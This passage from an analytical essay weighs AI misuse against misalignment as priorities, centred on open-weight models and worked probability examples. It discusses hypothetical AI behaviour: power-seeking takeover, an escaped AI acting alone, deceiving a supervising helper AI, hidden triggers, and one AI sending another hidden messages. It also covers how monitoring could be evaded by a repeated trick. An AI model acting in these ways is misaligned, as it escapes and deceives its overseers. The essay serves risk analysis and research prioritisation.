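Access also matters more for misuse, because each additional person who obtains a dangerous capability might use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, much as a developer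 can't recall published weights.

Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery, and nobody could have collected all the glass and metal. He expected that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities. He considered it lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

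Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways first. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require global cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

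Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups, is the closest of his categories to the worry about open weights. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage an attack could do. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably not last long if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

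A single careful developer can do little to prevent misuse. Bostrom wrote that one actor's caution would do "basically nothing" against a Type-1 vulnerability. Even if Anthropic aligned its models perfectly and nobody jailbroke them, an attacker could still download another developer's model.

Reducing the number of willing attackers would also help less than one might expect. Bostrom guessed that halving it would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would need to devastate civilisation. For example, if the number needed is between one and a million, with each power of ten equally likely, and a million willing attackers exist, then halving them lowers the risk by about 5%. This is because a factor of two is only about 0.3 of a power of ten, and the range spans six. The same reasoning is an argument against half-measures on open weights,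 because once millions of people have a truly catastrophic capability, taking it away from half of them achieves very little.

Bostrom left open whether his hypothesis is true but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His most realistic example was synthetic biology, not language models. An open-weight model would be a black ball only if it made mass killing easy enough, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that mid-2025 models did not make it that easy.

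Bostrom found only two general remedies, extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He described a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and calculated that at $140 a person per year it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He deliberately said almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considered well known. People who find such a system intolerable have a good reason to act earlier, while a dangerous technology still requires special equipment. At that stage, governments could screen the staff of certain laboratories and have a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone else.

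### The case for putting misalignment first

A misaligned system could cause a greater or more lasting loss than even a terrible pandemic, after which survivors could rebuild. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. If such a system took control, people might die out or permanently lose the ability to decide their own future.

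The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A system trying to cure a disease could use more laboratories, and it couldn't cure anything if people switched it off. Critics reply that a moderate amount of power might serve it nearly as well as an extreme amount, and that fighting humanity for the rest would have drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this could be true of a limited goal, such as having fun tonight, but not of an open-ended one, such as maximising pleasure, where more power always helps. They add that the drawbacks might be small for a system far more capable than people.

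Critics also doubt that an AGI would pursue any single goal. It might instead follow a collection of habits learned in training, as people often do. The two philosophers answer that a system must plan to count as AGI, and that training could select power-seeking habits because they work. They admit that this argument is speculative and would need extensive experimental evidence to establish. It also depends heavily on their assumption that the system could overpower humanity if it tried.

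Misuse can also do permanent damage. Whoever controlled an obedient AGI could use it to set up a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Permanence is therefore a stronger reason to prioritize misalignment over misuse by terrorists than over misuse by governments and AI companies.

Society also has more defences against criminals than against a hostile AI. Police can arrest terrorists and health services can treat their victims, and terrorists may also lose their nerve or run out of money. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social conditions affect misuse more than they would affect a sudden takeover, because a system powerful enough to take over is by assumption too powerful for society to restrain. A gradual takeover, in which people hand over more and more decisions under competitive pressure, would leave more time to object.

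Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was sure to win, whereas he expected misuse to get worse in stages. AI would make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person would kill two. He thought governments would then ban everything. He noted that the median death toll of attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero.

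He also gave the strongest objection to this, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that AI might pass from the mild stage to the catastrophic one before anyone attempts an attack. He considered that less likely, because AI would probably make attacks more frequent too, and he expected hacking to alarm people even if bioterrorism stayed rare.

A ban after the first attack would also come too late to contain the models already published. If progress were gradual, those models might be only a little more dangerous than the one used in the attack, and the ban would prevent the release of worse ones. But the ban would offer much less protection if people later found ways to make the published models much more capable.

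### Why a capable model may not be enough

Another argument for putting misalignment first is that people would find it hard to cause a catastrophe even with a capable model. It came up in the discussion under Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), an essay in favour of research on making models withstand hostile inputs.

One commenter doubted that misuse of closed models should be a priority for many people. Enormous damage from cybercrime or propaganda would probably take a huge number of requests to a model, so people would notice and restrict access long before the harm was comparable to ten million deaths. A biological attack might take only hundreds of requests, but the attackers would still need trial and error in a laboratory. Also, few competent people want to kill as many others as possible.

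Someone else pointed out that if catastrophes are hard to cause, a rogue AI should find it hard too. The commenter agreed in part, but thought the difficulty would hold back a rogue AI less than a terrorist with a chatbot. The terrorist has to ask the right questions and solve whatever the model can't. An escaped AI could work by itself for months, earn money, recruit followers and have them build a laboratory. People might also have to give up a lot to shut it down, even after noticing it.

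The commenter also thought companies could catch most attackers. Suppose that planning a biological attack takes 100 requests, and that a company's monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting each one. The chance of catching the attacker before the last request is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

With 200 such attackers, the chance that at least one finished would still be about 70%, so the commenter wanted companies to tighten their checks or shut the service down once a few investigations were open. The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being detected, but a trick that gets past the monitor once may get past it a hundred times.

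This is a reasonable argument for ranking misuse of closed models lower, but it doesn't apply to a downloaded model, where the developer has no chance of catching the attacker. O'Gara had likewise limited his argument to a world in which closed models stay more dangerous than open ones.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose that everyone able to use a certain model for mass killing has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that they all act independently. If there are *n* such people, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

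1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each capable user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 0.1% with 1,000 users and 9.5% with 100,000. With ten million, a catastrophe is almost certain. The one-in-a-million figure is invented. It resembles Bostrom's estimate of how many people would attempt mass destruction, but most people who attempt it in a given year would presumably fail.

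The more likely danger isn't automatically the one to work on. A funder deciding where to spend more money could estimate:

value of extra work = probability × severity × share of the risk that the work removes

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100,000 capable users, and that the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment in the same year is 5%. A certain sum of money would remove 5% of the risk from misuse or 1% of the risk from misalignment. Then:

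- misuse: 9.5% × 5% × severity of misuse = 0.475% × severity of misuse
- misalignment: 5% × 1% × severity of misalignment = 0.05% × severity of misalignment

Spending the money on preventing misuse does more good unless a misalignment catastrophe would be more than 9.5 times as severe as a misuse catastrophe. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Changed assumption | Chance of a misuse catastrophe in a year | Misalignment comes first if its severity is more than |
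|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 9.5 times that of misuse |
| 1,000 capable users | 0.1% | 0.1 times |
| Each user's chance is one in ten million | 1.0% | 1 time |
| The money removes 1% of misuse risk | 9.5% | 1.9 times |
| The 5% chance of misalignment is spread over 30 years, or 0.17% a year | 9.5% | About 280 times |

If the two dangers are equally severe, changing the number of users from 100,000 to 1,000 reverses which one should take priority. This is why publishing weights matters so much to people who put misuse first. Download counts are still a poor guide to the risk of misuse, because most people who download a model can't use it for mass killing, however helpful it is, and those who can are not a random sample.

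Severity depends on which catastrophes and which people one counts. A misuse catastrophe that only just met Bostrom's definition of devastation would kill about 1.2 billion people. Human extinction would kill about eight billion, or 6.7 times as many, but misuse would still come first on the original numbers. If the misuse catastrophe killed 100 million, extinction would be 80 times as severe and misalignment would come first. Counting the people who would otherwise live in future centuries makes extinction far more severe, and almost any plausible chance of it would then put misalignment first.

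Another important assumption is that users' chances of causing a catastrophe are independent. Users of the same model share its strengths and weaknesses, so it may be able to help nearly all of them or none. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is good enough to help anyone cause a catastrophe, and that if it is, each user's chance is one in 10,000. The average chance per user is still one in a million, but with 100,000 users, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 9.5% to about 1%. The expected number of catastrophes in the year is unchanged, because about ten would be expected in that 1% of cases. Misuse therefore deserves the same priority as before if each catastrophe would do as much harm as the last, but much less if the first would destroy most of what there is to lose.

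One attack can also make later attacks more or less likely. It might inspire imitators or, as Alexander expects, frighten governments into measures that stop the next one.

Published estimates can't simply replace the invented numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about epidemics that kill over 100,000 people, and such an epidemic could be thousands of times less deadly than Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The AI Impacts estimates for human extinction or similar disempowerment were not for a single year.

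The share of the risk that extra work would remove is at least as uncertain. O'Gara reported that Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on attacks against AI models, thought 90% of published defences were roughly useless. The field had by then produced thousands of papers over a decade, so it is hard to be confident that more money would remove even 5% of the risk from misuse.

Some alignment funding would also pay for work that would happen anyway. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) note that alignment has commercial as well as safety value. They advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support specifically the alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. Companies already have good reason to make their chatbots follow instructions, so a public grant for that purpose may not reduce risk.

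### Racing to prevent someone else's misuse

People worried about misuse and people worried about misalignment often want the same policies, but they can disagree sharply about how fast to develop AGI. According to an argument that circulated in 2023, someone who fears misuse might want to develop it as fast as possible for three reasons.

1. Whoever controls AGI will have enormous power over everyone else. A company that trusts itself more than its rivals, or more than a foreign government, will want to get there first.
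2. Weaker AI may become able to help with bioweapons and large cyberattacks before anyone has AI strong enough to defend against them. A company that considers itself responsible will want to build the defensive AI quickly.
3. Jailbreaks are hard to prevent. A cautious company might therefore develop its models quickly in private and sell only as much access as it needs to pay for the work.

A company following this reasoning would have less time to find out what is happening inside its models. It would be tempted to use the quickest fix that seems to work for each problem and to cut short its tests for deception. Losing this time matters more for misalignment than for misuse, because a company can reduce misuse by restricting who uses a model, but those restrictions don't change the model's own aims.

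Two well-intentioned companies could each believe itself the more trustworthy and race the other, increasing the risk of an accident out of fear of misuse. Bostrom describes a similar situation using the Manhattan Project. In his example, the project's physicists calculate a 1% chance that the first atomic explosion will ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and they need ten more years to settle the question. The project's leaders might still go ahead, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

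Calling such a race suicidal won't persuade everyone in it. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 10% may think winning is worth the risk, especially if it expects others to race regardless. One reply to the 2023 argument pointed out that a 10% chance of AI takeover is obviously unacceptable to the public, even if the likely winner would accept it. Without government intervention, the public has no say in whether developers take that risk.

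Open weights make the second reason for racing more persuasive, since they put capable models in attackers' hands sooner. They also make a lead harder to keep. If the leading company publishes its model or has it stolen, rivals can catch up without building their own.

### When alignment helps the wrong people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reducing misalignment can conflict with reducing misuse even without a race, because alignment research may increase the risk of misuse. An AGI that does what its operators want would serve a would-be dictator well, whereas a misaligned one wouldn't reliably carry out his plans.

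An aligned AGI doesn't have to be dangerous in this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that developers must choose whose goals a system follows. If it took account of everyone's interests, no group would be excluded and open to exploitation by the others. Alignment can also be partial, so researchers might make a system safe enough not to seize power without making it fully obedient. But a partially aligned system could also be obedient enough to help with a catastrophic attack and still unreliable enough to turn against its developers later.

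It also matters whether a system's goals change when its operators' goals do. The two philosophers call it static alignment if the system keeps its operators' present goals even after they adopt others, and dynamic alignment if its goals change with theirs. A hospital might prefer dynamic alignment because it would not have to replace the system whenever its policies changed. So might a general who takes over the hospital and wants the system to help him find his enemies. A static system would be less useful to the general, but it might eventually pursue goals that nobody holds any more.

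Today's training methods tend to make models obedient. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Developers use this to make models helpful and honest as well as harmless. Harmlessness protects the public, but further training can easily remove it, leaving a helpful and honest assistant for anyone with bad intentions. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a version in which an AI system compares the answers, acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

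Publishing weights increases this effect, because someone with the weights can use every method the developer has, including ones that directly change the model's internal activity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that such a user is in a similar position to the designers.

Stanford's work on Alpaca supports the argument that alignment research can help people misuse AI. Teaching LLaMA to follow instructions made it far more useful to everyone, including scammers. But the training was cheap and used methods that were already public, so stopping alignment research now would do little to hinder anyone who wants to misuse a model like LLaMA. The argument is more worrying for AGI, because people might need better alignment methods before they could rely on it to carry out a long, complicated plan.

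Other safety measures involve similar conflicts. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and don't resist changes to their goals. A thief who steals a corrigible system can change its goals too. An AGI that acts on its own initiative might refuse to help a murderer, whereas one built as a passive tool couldn't decide to refuse. Keeping AI passive would reduce the risk of misalignment but might therefore increase the risk of misuse.

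Given these conflicts, it makes sense to ask who could use the results of each alignment project, which is close to what Guest and colleagues advise. Alignment is still worth pursuing, because an AGI that nobody can control would be little protection against dictators.

### Work that helps against both dangers

Making models harder to fool is one way to reduce both misuse and misalignment. O'Gara supported it because models that resist jailbreaks are less useful to criminals. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) supports it because many proposals for aligning a powerful AI rely on a helper AI to judge or supervise it. If the main system can find answers that fool the helper, training may teach it to deceive instead of to behave well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also favour this research because it aims to make a model's behaviour more stable rather than change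 its goals, so it gives attackers no obvious new tool. They add that a perfectly stable system with badly chosen goals would be hard to correct.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think government measures against misuse and misalignment conflict less often than technical ones. Slowing an AI race, requiring outside tests before release, making companies liable for harm and checking customers' identities could each reduce either danger and would rarely increase the other. They would therefore give such measures somewhat more weight than narrowly technical work.

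Publishing weights is one of the exceptions. It can make both misuse and misalignment more dangerous by giving more people access to a model, but it also helps independent alignment researchers and keeps powerful AI from belonging to only a few organisations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't claim to know the net effect.

### The objection to separating misuse from misalignment

Richard Ngo, who had worked on the subject at OpenAI, proposed in a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, that people stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to act on its own. Apart from that first instruction, the AI could behave just like one that chose the same harmful plan itself.

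He gave several pairs of problems that seem different but call for much the same technical work.

| Misalignment | Misuse | Shared work |
|---|---|---|
| An AI does something harmful | A user asks for something harmful | Monitoring what people and AI systems do |
| An AI seems to share its developer's aims, then abruptly changes its behaviour | An attacker has hidden a trigger in the model that changes its behaviour | Finding the rare inputs that cause the change |
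| One AI sends another a hidden message that makes it do harm | A person jailbreaks an AI | Stopping inputs that make a model misbehave |

Ngo thought that who was involved mattered more for policy than whether a human or an AI had the idea. The worst bioweapons have probably come from states, although people often worry that terrorists will use open models to make bioweapons. A state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes weights, and open models might help other people defend themselves against that state. Someone who worries mainly about states could therefore want more open models, rather than fewer as people worried mainly about terrorists do.

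Ngo suggested the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. Often nobody would need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge. Small coalitions are a danger when AI is widely available, and large ones when only a few organisations control it. He hoped a common term would keep AI safety from splitting into two camps.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, had already questioned the usual division between misuse and misalignment. She thought a likely bad outcome was AI that gives some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources they don't care about. In this case, nobody sets out to do harm, and the AI does exactly what its owners ask.

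Ngo's argument is convincing for a company that runs a closed model, because its engineers can search the same records for customers who want to kill people and for agents that disobey. It is less convincing for open weights, because once people have downloaded a model, there is no central monitoring that work on misuse and misalignment could share. The remaining defenses against the two can be quite different. A developer can examine a model for bad aims before publishing it, but can't examine everyone who will use it. Police can watch for people with a motive and for suspicious purchases, but this won't necessarily reveal a rogue AI.

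The term "coalition" also fits some attackers badly, such as a lone man who wants to kill as many people as possible rather than seize power. And whatever the two dangers are called, a funder with one grant must still choose between a laboratory that studies AI deception and one that develops vaccines.

### What open weights do to both kinds of protection

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that nobody has central control over open-weight AI, so it can't be permanently aligned against either terrorism or AI that turns against humans. This is a problem both for people who prioritise misuse and for those who prioritise misalignment. If researchers eventually found a way to make AI reliably care about people, a closed developer could apply it to every copy it runs. An open developer could apply it before publication, but some users would remove it on purpose and others might damage it by accident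 while adapting the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer, but it mainly protects against misuse that depends on specialised knowledge and wouldn't prevent anyone from training a model to pursue harmful goals.

Alexander nevertheless thought that open models added little to the danger of a takeover. He reasoned that nobody, including the closed companies, yet knew how to align a very powerful AI. If the closed companies did work it out, their aligned systems would have about six months to warn people and prepare before open models caught up. He expected the defenders to keep their advantage after that.

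The six months roughly match the lags that testers measured in 2026, but the rest of the argument is less certain. The leading systems would have to be aligned, people would have to listen to their warnings, and it would have to be possible to build the defences in half a year. Half a year may be realistic for software, but it is much harder to believe for a new pathogen, whether a terrorist or a rogue AI is behind it.

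### The conditions for each priority

Misuse should take priority when a model gives many people a real chance of killing on a very large scale and governments have effective measures they haven't yet taken. The case is stronger if the weights are public or soon will be, because the developer can no longer watch for attackers. It is also stronger for someone who cares mainly about people alive today and expects AI capable of a takeover to be many years away. Compulsory screening of DNA orders is an obvious first step.

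Misalignment should come first when developers are close to building systems that could escape human control and the necessary research would take years, because by the time a clear warning came, it would be too late to start. It should also come first for someone who gives great weight to future generations, unless the chance of a takeover is tiny or extra research would hardly reduce it. If the most dangerous models stay closed and monitoring works well, extra work on misuse would achieve less.

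Which risk should take priority may change over time. Early on, misuse of limited AI tools might be the greater danger, and later, loss of control over much stronger systems. If researchers then learned to align those systems, misuse would become the main worry again, because a few people would command something extremely powerful and obedient. The worry would then be governments and company executives more than terrorists. Safeguards against outside users would do little to stop them, and publishing weights might even reduce the danger by spreading power more widely.

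Different people can also reasonably choose different priorities in the same year. The hypothetical comparison assumed that a given sum removes 5% of one risk or 1% of the other, but these shares depend on who does the work. A virologist who could help design a DNA screening system, but would be a beginner at alignment research, should probably work on screening even if misalignment is the greater danger.
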